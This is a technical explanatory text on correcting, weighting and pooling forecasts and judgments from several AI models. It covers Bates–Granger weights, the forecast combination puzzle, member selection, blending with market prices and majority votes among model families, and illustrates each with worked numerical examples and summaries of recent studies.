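In the marking study by Corsi and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to fit corrections and the rest to test them. When the models marked 165 assignments five times each, the marks hardly changed, so almost all of the error was systematic. The models also shared much of this error, and averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best model.

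The models' marks were too low on average and varied too little. Their weighted average was 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for work marked 70 or above. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks reduced its average absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Also stretching the marks until they varied as much as the human marks raised the error to 7.6 points.

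Stretching failed because estimates should vary less than the truth when the estimator is unsure. The factor that minimizes squared error is

correlation with human marks × (spread of human marks / spread of AI marks).

Matching the spread of the models' marks to that of human marks ignores how well the two correlate. At Manchester Metropolitan, matching the spread required stretching the models' weighted average by a factor of 1.91. But its rank correlation with human marks was only 0.39, which suggests that the best factor was about 0.75 and that the spread should have been reduced. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Nottingham and 1.4 for Cambridge, so a stretch that suited Cambridge would have made the marks at the other two universities worse.

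The shift needed varied more between models than between universities. Depending on the university, Claude's marks were on average 3.4 to 4.2 points too low, GPT's 2.6 to 2.9 and Gemini's 0.8 to 1.8. A shift fitted to Claude at one university would have worked fairly well for Claude at the other two, but adding Claude's 3.9 points to Gemini's marks would have left them 2 to 3 points too high.

Changing the prompt also changed the errors. Telling the models how often each grade usually occurs made Claude and Gemini more accurate, but it lowered GPT's marks by a further 0.9 points. A shift fitted to GPT under the old prompt would therefore have been too small under the new one. Telling the models to avoid using a narrow range of marks made Claude less accurate and did not improve either of the others.

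## Choosing weights for a pool of AI forecasts

Once a team has corrected each system's errors, it must decide how much each forecast should count. The simplest choice is to count them all equally. Unequal weights can in theory make the combined forecast much more accurate, but the team has to estimate them from past cases, and those estimates contain errors.

### Common pooling rules

Suppose three systems give an event probabilities of 50%, 60% and 95%. The pooled forecast depends heavily on the rule:

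| Rule | Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 60% |
| Harmonic mean | Average 1/p, then invert | 64% |
| Arithmetic mean | Average the probabilities | 68% |
| Log-odds mean | Average the log-odds, then convert back | 75% |
| Learned linear pooling | Multiply each probability by its weight and add (maximum 100%) | 46% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | Multiply each log-odds by its weight, add, then convert back | 66% |

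The last two rows use weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, chosen here for illustration. In practice a team fits them to past questions.

The median ignores how far the 95% forecast lies from the others. This helps if that forecast is a mistake, but it discards useful information if the system that made it has found decisive news. The log-odds mean gives the 95% forecast more influence than the arithmetic mean does.

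Unlike the median and the other two means, the harmonic mean can give an event and its opposite pooled chances that don't add up to 100%. The same systems' forecasts for the opposite event would be 50%, 40% and 5%, which have a harmonic mean of 12%. The pooled chances of the event and its opposite then add up to only 76%.

Learned weights that add up to 1 only change how much each system counts. If they add up to something else, they also correct the pooled forecast. With the weights in the table, which total 0.7, three forecasts of 60% become 42% under linear pooling and 57% under log-odds pooling. When weights total less than 1, linear pooling lowers the pooled forecast, which suits systems that lean toward "yes", while log-odds pooling moves it toward 50%, which suits overconfident systems.

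### The weights that minimize error

John Bates and Clive Granger derived the best weights in 1969, in the article that also contains the air travel forecasts discussed earlier. Suppose systems A and B have no overall bias, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the pool has no overall bias either, and the variance of its error is

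V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

This is a parabola in w, so it is lowest where its slope is zero:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Then A's weight is w = (4 − 1.6)/(5 − 3.2) = 1.33, and B's is −0.33. The pool's error variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone and 2.05 for equal weights.

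B's weight is positive only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here. At 0.5, B's weight is zero and the pool is just A. If the errors are independent, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the variance is again 0.8. In theory, B is as useful when its errors closely follow A's as when they are unrelated.

A negative weight on B can help because the gap between B and A indicates A's error. The pooled estimate can be written as A + (A − B)/3. B's errors are larger than A's and usually go the same way, so when A is 5 units too high, B is on average 8 units too high. If the true harvest is 80 million tonnes, A's forecast might be 85 and B's 88. B's higher forecast suggests that A's is too high, so the formula lowers A's estimate to 84, whereas a plain average would raise it to 86.5.

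This works only if the correlation stays high. If it falls to 0.5 on new questions, the same weights give a variance of 1.33, which is worse than using A alone. Negative weights can easily arise with similar AI systems. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the same condition for them. When two systems are about equally accurate, a correlation slightly below 1 can meet this condition, but only if their standard deviations differ a little. With standard deviations of 10 and 11, for example, the correlation must exceed 0.91.

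For more than two systems, Liu and Vasnev give the general formula

weights = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι),

where Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and ι is a column of ones. A team with 15 systems would have to estimate 15 variances and 105 covariances.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, weights estimated in this way often do worse than equal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. When Liu and Vasnev combined unemployment forecasts by six members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using estimated weights gave a mean squared error about 3% higher than using the plain average. Freely fitted weights also did worse in Siegert and Stephenson's sea temperature forecasts.

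*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation of why equal weights can beat estimated ones. If the best weights are nearly equal, they improve little on equal weights, and errors in estimating them can outweigh that improvement. For two systems, estimating the weight adds variance equal to the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. If a team fits the weight by regression on n independent past cases, the added variance is about V/n, where V is the variance of the combined forecast's error with the best weights.

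Suppose two systems have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which give a variance of 0.818, against 0.828 for equal weights. If the team fits the weights to 30 past questions, estimation error raises the variance to about 0.845, so equal weights are better. The team would need more than about 80 past questions for fitted weights to be better. In the earlier example, where B's errors were twice as large as A's, fitting to even ten past questions would give a variance of about 0.88, far below the 2.05 for equal weights. Fitting is most useful when the systems differ greatly in accuracy.

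Choosing better weights may improve the combined forecast only a little. For the air travel forecasts, the best weights in hindsight were 0.475 and 0.525, which would have lowered the mean squared error only from 150.0 to 149.9.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation, based on how researchers test for differences in accuracy. Two pools with the same members must have surprisingly different weights before a test can reliably detect a difference in their accuracy, because variability in the members' own forecasts can hide the effect of the weights. If so, when fitted weights fail to beat equal weights, that is only weak evidence that they are no better.

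Equal weights require no estimates, but they assume that the forecasts are interchangeable (Clemen and Winkler, 1986). This assumption is more reasonable for three leading models from different developers than for one leading model and two small ones.

Several compromises exist between equal weights and free fitting. One is to ignore the correlations and weight each system by 1 divided by its error variance. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, this gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a variance of 1.31, which is better than equal weights but worse than A alone. Another is to require weights that are not negative and add up to 1, which in that example gives A all the weight. *Forecast combinations* notes that these restrictions amount to a special case of the lasso, a regression method that can set some weights to exactly zero.

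In *Improved methods of combining forecasts* (1984), Granger and Ramanathan instead recommended adding a constant to the weighted sum and letting the weights add up to any number. When they forecast quarterly hog prices, this worked better than requiring the weights to add up to 1. The constant can correct an overall bias, so their method combines bias correction with weighting, as the superensemble does for weather forecasts.

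### A test with 70 AI forecasters

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could match a stronger one. They took 70 language models' forecasts from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18 models that had answered at least 1,000 yes-or-no questions in common. In each group they set aside the strongest model and pooled every pair of the others, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They fitted non-negative weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

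| Rule | Groups with a pair that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Log-odds mean | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

Learned linear pooling also had a lower Brier score than the arithmetic mean for 85% of the pairs. Larger pools added little. Learned linear pooling succeeded in 12 groups with three weaker models and in 11 with four or five.

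The result of 11 out of 16 groups overstates what a user could expect. Peng and colleagues used the test questions to find the best of the 15 to 136 pairs in each group, whereas a user would have to choose a pair before knowing the outcomes. One fixed rule, which gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100% and uses no past data, succeeded in 10 groups by the same standard, although it worked for only 4% of pairs. The researchers also used the test questions to identify the strongest model, which makes the comparison harder for the pairs. The 28% figure is more informative than the count of 11 groups because it includes every pair.

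The way Peng and colleagues divided the data may also have helped the learned weights perform well. Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. Peng and colleagues split the parts at random, so parts of the same question could fall in both halves. The two halves also covered the same period, whereas a user would have to fit weights on old questions and apply them to new ones.

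Much of the gain probably came from bias correction, which was possible because the weights did not have to add up to 1. For the best linear pairs, the weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.80 in nine of the 16 groups, including all five with the clearest gains, and to about 1 in the other seven. In a second test, which required at least 4,000 shared questions, all nine groups had totals below 0.80, and the share of successful pairs rose to 67%.

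The effect is clear in one group, whose strongest model, Claude 3 Opus, had a Brier score of 0.180. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large together scored 0.152 under learned linear pooling, with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. If both forecasts were 60%, the pooled forecast was 41%, and if both were 100%, it was 68%. The same two models scored 0.173 under learned log-odds pooling, which had no constant, so it could move forecasts toward or away from 50% but could not lower them all. Its worse score is what one would expect if the models' forecasts were biased toward "yes", as they were in Spiro's study.

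Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain their results. They applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately, then took the one with the best test score. That model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups but the best pair in only 2, so pooling seems to add something beyond recalibration. However, they did not recalibrate the strongest model. They also did not test an equal-weight average of two recalibrated models, so we can't tell how much the learned weights contributed.

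Only 2 of the 16 groups had a pair that matched or beat the strongest model at a lower combined price for input text.

### Learned weights and contaminated questions

Peng and colleagues used forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Models asked about past events may have learned the outcomes in training, a problem called contamination. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, studied 15 models on questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site. The models could not search the web.

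Douven tested the pooling rules on 94 questions resolved after every model's training data ended. Two learned rules were fitted on 160 earlier questions. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model's probability a fixed weight, and the other was a small neural network, which can combine the probabilities in more complicated ways. The logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.241 and the neural network 0.264, while the arithmetic mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343.

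Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, achieving seven eighths of the logistic regression's improvement over the arithmetic mean. Much of that improvement may therefore have come from staying closer to 50%. The regression's forecasts also contained some useful information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the regression had a 63% chance of giving the higher probability to the one that happened. The arithmetic mean had a 50% chance, which is no better than guessing.

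Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven found that models whose errors were less like the others' tended to have larger weights, positive or negative, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the size of the weights. Douven concludes that the regression used differences between the models' errors rather than just picking the best models. But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be due to chance, and individual weights are hard to estimate when the models' forecasts are similar.

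Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitated the neural network. One formula used only the difference between Gemini Pro's probability and Claude Haiku's, and scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the regression. Douven sees this as evidence that a few complementary errors account for most of the benefit. The formula may instead have scored well because it can only give forecasts between 27% and 73%, which is an advantage on questions where the average forecast does worse than a forecast of 50%.

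Contamination makes past performance a poor basis for weights, because a model may get too much weight for outcomes it memorized from its training data. In Douven's original set of 208 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of those resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of those resolved later. On all 208, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten commercial models. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, it was only 8.9% worse.

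This problem could have affected Douven's 160 training questions, though not the 94 test questions. The learned rules still beat the arithmetic mean, but weights fitted on uncontaminated questions might have been quite different.

### Different weights for different subjects

A system can be reliable on one subject and biased on another, so a team may want separate weights for each subject. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested this with 18 language models that rated how likely news headlines were to be genuine. They altered half of the headlines by swapping the groups mentioned, such as men and women. They measured a model's ethnic bias as the average likelihood it gave to good news about White people minus the average it gave to good news about African Americans.

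On genuine headlines, this difference was positive for all 18 models and averaged 0.24. Equally weighted pools of eight models also had a difference of 0.24. Averaging left the average bias unchanged, as it must mathematically, although Abels and Lenaerts write that it can exacerbate bias. It did make some biases easier to detect. On altered headlines about gender, the pool had a statistically significant bias, but only a minority of the individual models did.

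They then fitted weights in two ways. One gave each model the same weight for all headlines, and the other could give it different weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity. The results for pools of eight language models were:

| Weights | Accuracy | Ethnic bias, genuine headlines | Ethnic bias, altered headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 65.2% | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Fitted, same for all subjects | 70.3% | +0.14 | +0.11 |
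| Fitted by subject | 70.1% | +0.14 | +0.07 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting weights at all. Fitting them by subject further reduced bias on altered headlines about ethnicity but did not improve overall accuracy. It helped more in pools that combined people with the language models that scored best on a general knowledge test, raising accuracy from 77.2% to 81.3% and reducing ethnic bias on genuine headlines from 0.13 to 0.04.

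One reason may be that the people's errors differed more from one another, so weighting could offset more of them. When every member is biased in the same direction, positive weights that add up to 1 can reduce the bias only by favouring the less biased members. Even the least biased language model had a difference of 0.06 on genuine headlines about ethnicity.

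## Choosing which AI systems to include in a pool

A team with too few past questions to fit weights can choose a few systems and give them equal weight. The team must still choose carefully, because how much a system improves a pool depends on which others are already in it.

### Accuracy and disagreement

The gain from averaging the three forecasts of the parliamentary bill was equal to their variance. This is one case of an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. For an equally weighted pool,

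squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean.

Suppose the true harvest is 80 million tonnes and three systems estimate 81, 84 and 93. Their errors are 1, 4 and 13, so the average squared error is 62. The mean estimate is 86, and the three estimates differ from it by 5, 2 and 7, so the average squared difference is 26. The identity gives 62 − 26 = 36, which is the square of the mean's error of 6.

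The pool therefore never does worse than its average member, but it can do much worse than its best one. Here the system that answered 81 has a squared error of only 1.

Choosing members that disagree more does not always make a pool more accurate. If the third system had answered 99 instead of 93, the spread term would have risen from 26 to 62, but the members' average squared error would have roughly doubled, so the pool's squared error would have risen from 36 to 64. If it had answered 75, the spread term would have fallen to 14 and the pool would have been exactly right. More disagreement reduces the pool's error only if it
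raises the spread term by more than it raises the members' average squared error. Douven similarly argues that the identity's three terms can't vary independently, so one cannot conclude from the identity that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. He cites forecasting data in which crowds with a wider spread had larger errors.

A more useful question is whether one more system would improve an existing pool. Suppose a pool of n equally weighted systems has a typical error v, a candidate has a typical error s, and the correlation between their errors is r. If neither has an overall bias, adding the candidate with equal weight helps when

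s² + 2nrsv < (2n + 1)v².

A candidate whose errors are unrelated to those of a pool of four can have a typical error up to 3 times the pool's and still improve it. The limit falls to 1.6 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.09 times at a correlation of 0.9. To help, a system that repeats the pool's errors must be almost as accurate as the whole pool, which is usually more accurate than most of its members.

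### A weaker model that was hard to replace

Teams can often run only a fixed number of forecasts per question. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting. They tried all 101 divisions that use at most three forecasts from any one model, testing them on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems.

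The best team had two forecasts from the trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The researchers then excluded each member in turn and found the best team without it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, excluding Grok lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, excluding the trained model by about 0.6, and excluding GPT-5 or Gemini by less than 0.1 each. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from Gemini's than GPT-5's or Kimi's did.

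Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini alone caused only a small loss, but excluding both might have caused a much larger one, because each could take the other's place.

The evidence for this team is weak. Aitchison and colleagues searched for the best division of forecasts among models on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and gave no confidence intervals. The gain of 1.7 points is also small, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 70% to about 71%. They conclude that taking every forecast from the best single model is a poor strategy, but their limit of three forecasts per model excluded that strategy from the search. All four researchers work for Mantic, a forecasting company with a commercial interest in the result.

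A team can reduce the risk of choosing a pool that did well only by luck if it chooses the members on one set of past questions and tests the pool on another. This risk grows quickly with the number of candidates, since 15 systems can form 3,003 different pools of five.

### Choosing systems by the information they add

For true-or-false questions, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* combines accuracy and disagreement into one measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which the systems' answers reduce uncertainty about the truth. If half of all statements are true, the uncertainty before any system answers is 1 bit. A system that is right 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits. Adding a second system with independent errors removes another 0.18 bits if it is equally accurate, or another 0.08 if it is right only 70% of the time. Adding an exact copy of the first system removes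 nothing more.

This is why picking the most accurate systems is best when errors are independent but can fail when they are correlated. If systems err equally often on true and false statements, the paper's formula for a candidate is

new information = its own information − overlap between its answers and the pool's + dependence between its errors and the pool's.

For the exact copy, this gives 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0. The last term is added because knowing a pattern in the errors helps us work out the truth, much as a negative weight can use one system's error to correct another's. So it is not always best to choose the systems whose answers overlap least.

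Checking every possible pool soon becomes impractical, so the paper's method adds one system at a time, always choosing the one that contributes the most information beyond the systems already in the pool. The method estimates this information gain from questions with known answers. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, the method worked better than choosing the same number of systems by accuracy alone.

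One example in the paper is the true statement that axonal transport, the movement of material along a nerve fibre, runs in both directions. Three of four models from different developers got it right, although the four averaged only 72% accuracy. A group of GPT models that averaged 81% mostly got it wrong. A single question shows only that such a failure can happen.

Even a well-chosen pool has a limit if all the available systems share errors. Suppose every system is right with probability α, and the hidden variables that determine their errors all have correlation ρ with one another. The paper proves that even with unlimited systems and the best possible combining rule, the error rate cannot fall below

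Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For systems that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 3% if ρ is 0.2 and 12% if ρ is 0.5.

### Pools that gained little

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, tested four recent models on prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all read the same stored search results. On 144 questions with known outcomes, their last forecasts and several combinations scored as follows:

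| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models' scores | 0.225 |
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of the four forecasts | 0.219 |
| Median of the four forecasts | 0.215 |
| Half models' mean, half market price | 0.189 |
| One fifth models' mean, four fifths market price | 0.179 |
| Market price | 0.176 |

Taking the mean improved on the average member by only about 0.006. The identity implies that the models' forecasts were typically about 8 points from their mean, so they disagreed too little for pooling to help much.

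The models also lacked some of the same information, which no choice of members or weights can recover. On one question about an album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues gave a language model the outcomes and had it diagnose the forecasts that were furthest behind the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread.

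Using different search services might help a pool more than using different models. When Gemini used each of four services in turn, its Brier score varied by up to 0.043, compared with 0.027 between the best and worst of the four models. About four fifths of the web pages turned up in only one service's results. Tao and colleagues suggested pooling the services' results but did not test this.

Pooling helped football forecasts even less. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. They added up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so their Brier scores run from 0 to 2. Averaging the seven forecasts improved on the average member's score by 0.0047, while access to web search improved scores by 0.023, about five times as much. The pool scored better than four of its members and worse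 than the other three, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. High correlation is partly desirable here, since good forecasters should all favour the stronger team. There may also have been little avoidable error left. The best model with web search scored 0.497 two hours before kickoff, close to the 0.498 scored by the bookmakers' closing odds.

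Schröder and colleagues also used 28 combinations of model, prompt and web access to predict the winner of each group before the tournament. All 28 chose Portugal in Group K, which Colombia won, so no vote among them could have picked Colombia. Portugal may still have been the right favourite.

Pooling can do worse than the average member when the measure isn't squared error. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), models predicted which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised, and GPT-5 Mini's and GPT-5's both had about 0.71. A pool of all three had about 0.69, lower than any of its members. The Krogh–Vedelsby identity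 doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the squared error of an average, not to correlations between rankings. Pooling only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the improvement over Gemini alone was not statistically significant.

### What separates gains from failures

These results differ partly because they use different comparisons. The average model in the Kickstarter study had a correlation of about 0.51, and nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the best. Claude models were among the leaders on common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom of the language models in this study. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 other projects, the new ranking of the models correlated with the old one at only 0.54. A pool that loses to the best model in hindsight may still beat the model a user would have chosen in advance.

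However, if one system is known to be far ahead, equal weights usually waste its advantage. This happened with gpt-oss-20b in the Fermi experiment, where different models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, averaging two unbiased systems beats using the better one alone only if the other's typical error is less than 23% larger.

Pooling works better when systems of similar accuracy err in opposite directions. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the weights of people and objects and the prices of products from photographs. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and one too high, and the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Across the tasks, the median of the different models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses. Raising one model's temperature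 to vary its answers gave no significant benefit. If the models' biases are stable, correcting each model before pooling would remove much of the same error, so pooling would add less.

The evidence each system can access also matters. If a team's systems already share a search service, a model with access to other sources may be a better addition than another leading model that uses the same search results.

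### Adding market prices and human forecasts

A human crowd or a prediction market can supply information that language models lack. An influential early comparison, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), pooled 12 models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with forecasts from 925 people in a three-month tournament. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two crowds, but 31 questions are too few to rule out a substantial difference.

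Later results show that the choice of human benchmark matters. Douven compared 15 models with prices on Manifold Markets, using the price at each model's training cutoff to limit the market's advantage from later news. On average, the models' Brier scores were still almost twice the market's.

A less accurate crowd can still be worth adding to a pool. In a second experiment, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17–28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was even more accurate, perhaps because the models lost some of their own information when they revised their answers.

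Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, worked out when a model improves an existing forecast. Let d be the model's probability minus the market's, and e the market's probability minus the outcome. The best weight for the model and the resulting improvement in Brier score are

- weight = −(mean of d × e)/(mean of d²)
- improvement = (mean of d × e)²/(mean of d²)

Suppose the market repeatedly gives a probability of 70%, and the model 55%, for events that happen 67% of the time. The market is 3 points too high and the model 12 points too low. In a weighted average of the two, the best weight for the model is 0.2, which gives 67% and improves on the market's Brier score by 0.0009. The model helps even though it is much less accurate, because its forecast and the true frequency are both below the market's forecast. If such events happened 75% of the time, the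 best weight for the model would be negative.

Tiwari and colleagues combined forecasts from four language models with existing forecasts from markets, human crowds or statistical methods on 4,974 past questions. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated existing forecasts (0.0757). Combining all four models with the existing forecasts still lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The researchers fitted separate weights for each source and used only outcomes that would have been available when each forecast was due.

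The models contributed less on questions with more participants. Their total weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The improvement was 0.0037 on Manifold but 0.0004 on Polymarket, a real-money market, where it was not statistically significant. Combining the models with the existing forecast helped about half as much when the models had been shown that forecast, which fits the earlier result for GPT-4 and Claude 2.

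The models made their forecasts after the events had happened, so the results warrant some caution. Tiwari and colleagues required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, but this cannot rule out every leak. In a later test on 1,173 questions, the estimated improvement was similar, at 0.0023, but its confidence interval included zero.

In FORECASTGYM, the models could not improve the market's forecasts. The scores for the market, the models and their blends imply that the best weight for the models' mean forecast was zero or slightly negative. By contrast, a blend with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster beat the market price on busy markets. A team therefore needs past questions from a market to decide whether to blend its models' forecasts with that market's prices.

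People can also complement AI systems by judging individual cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined physicians' diagnoses of written medical cases with those of five language models, and the mixed groups outperformed both physicians alone and models alone. In the Kickstarter study, however, Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome and the best human ranking had 0.45, and combining the two gave 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone.

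Weighting each judgment by its confidence may make a person useful to a pool even if they are less accurate than the AI systems in it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* tested teams on predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task on which language models were more accurate than human experts. Adding a human to a team of models always helped when the combining rule used each member's confidence on each question, but did not always help when the rule left out confidence. Confidence weighting can give a person more influence on the questions they know well, whereas the Kickstarter study gave the human ranking the same weight for every project.

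## Majority votes and panels of AI judges

Many questions require a choice instead of a number, for example which of four rules governs a legal case or which of two essays is better. The simplest way to combine such answers is to take a vote.

### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger odd-numbered group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

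If three voters are each 80% accurate and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With nine such voters, it would be right 98% of the time. But if each voter were only 40% accurate, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, making it less accurate than a single voter.

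Voters can make the same mistakes even if they don't influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or the same distracting conditions. Misleading questions have the same effect. Suppose each voter has a 90% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions, but only a 40% chance on the rest, which are misleading. Each voter is then 80% accurate overall. A majority vote is 84.8% accurate with three voters and 85.7% with five, but adding more lowers the accuracy toward 80%, because a very large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

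As Fortuna and Bertalanič collected more answers to a question from one language model, the vote settled on the model's most common answer, whether or not it was correct. Voting among thirty answers instead of two raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

### When a vote loses to its best member

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Suppose one voter is 90% accurate and two others are each 70% accurate and always agree. The two always form the majority, so the vote is 70% accurate regardless of how the best voter answers.

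Even if all three erred independently, the vote would be only 86.8% accurate, below the best voter's 90%. The two weaker voters would each have to be more than 75% accurate for the vote to beat the best voter. At exactly 75%, each has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, so if both disagree with the best voter, their combined odds of 9 to 1 only match the best voter's.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than each of the best four models alone. The models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, with four options each and no web access. The vote got 84.3% right, about 10 points better than the average model. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, and the weakest got 57.7%.

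Shared errors explain most of this shortfall. Fifteen independent voters with the models' average accuracy of about 75% would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time. But when these models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively know the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

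Voting can't reach 98.4% because it can't distinguish a lone right answer from a lone wrong one. On a question about who may grant financial leasing, one model was right and 14 were wrong. A rule that chose the lone dissenter's answer would get this question right, but it would fail on most other questions with a lone dissenter, because the dissenter is usually wrong. Reaching 98.4% would require knowing which model to trust on each question, which is nearly the same as knowing the answer.

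Some of the remaining 1.6% is due to missing information. One of the five questions that every model missed was about a government resolution whose text the models had not received.

### Voting within families first

Near-copies of one model can dominate a vote in the same way as the two 70% voters. *Hidden Clones* examined this with its 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five were versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL. *Hidden Clones* estimates that the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test. Its method measures how many separate patterns the models' errors form, and the estimate depends on this choice of method. On the test where it gives 2.9, the usual formula for the effective number of voters gives about 1.8.

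One remedy is to have the models in each family vote, then hold a vote among the families. The study tested this on questions that the best model had answered correctly but an ordinary vote, weighted by accuracy, had got wrong. These made up 1.5–6.5% of each test. Family voting scored 18–26% on them. The ordinary vote scored 0% because the questions were selected for its failures, so no other rule could have done worse.

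Over all questions, family voting was slightly worse than the ordinary vote on two of the three tests and slightly better on the third:

| Test | Best single model | Ordinary weighted vote | Family vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 82.9% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| GQA (multi-step questions) | 64.3% | 64.0% | 64.2% |

On VQAv2, the gain of 26 points on 2.5% of the questions added about 0.65 points overall. But family voting also lost 1.5 points on the 48% of questions where the models disagreed but the best model and the ordinary vote were both right, which subtracted about 0.7 points overall. Family voting gives a small, weak family more influence than an ordinary vote does, and sometimes that family is wrong.

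A gentler correction beat the ordinary vote by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three tests. It reduced the weight of models from large families, roughly halving it for the five Qwen2.5 models, and gave more weight to families with a strong member. A larger gain came from a program trained on questions with known answers to recognize when a minority answer was right. It reached 66.5% on GQA, more than 2 points above the best single model.

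### Nine judges worth two votes

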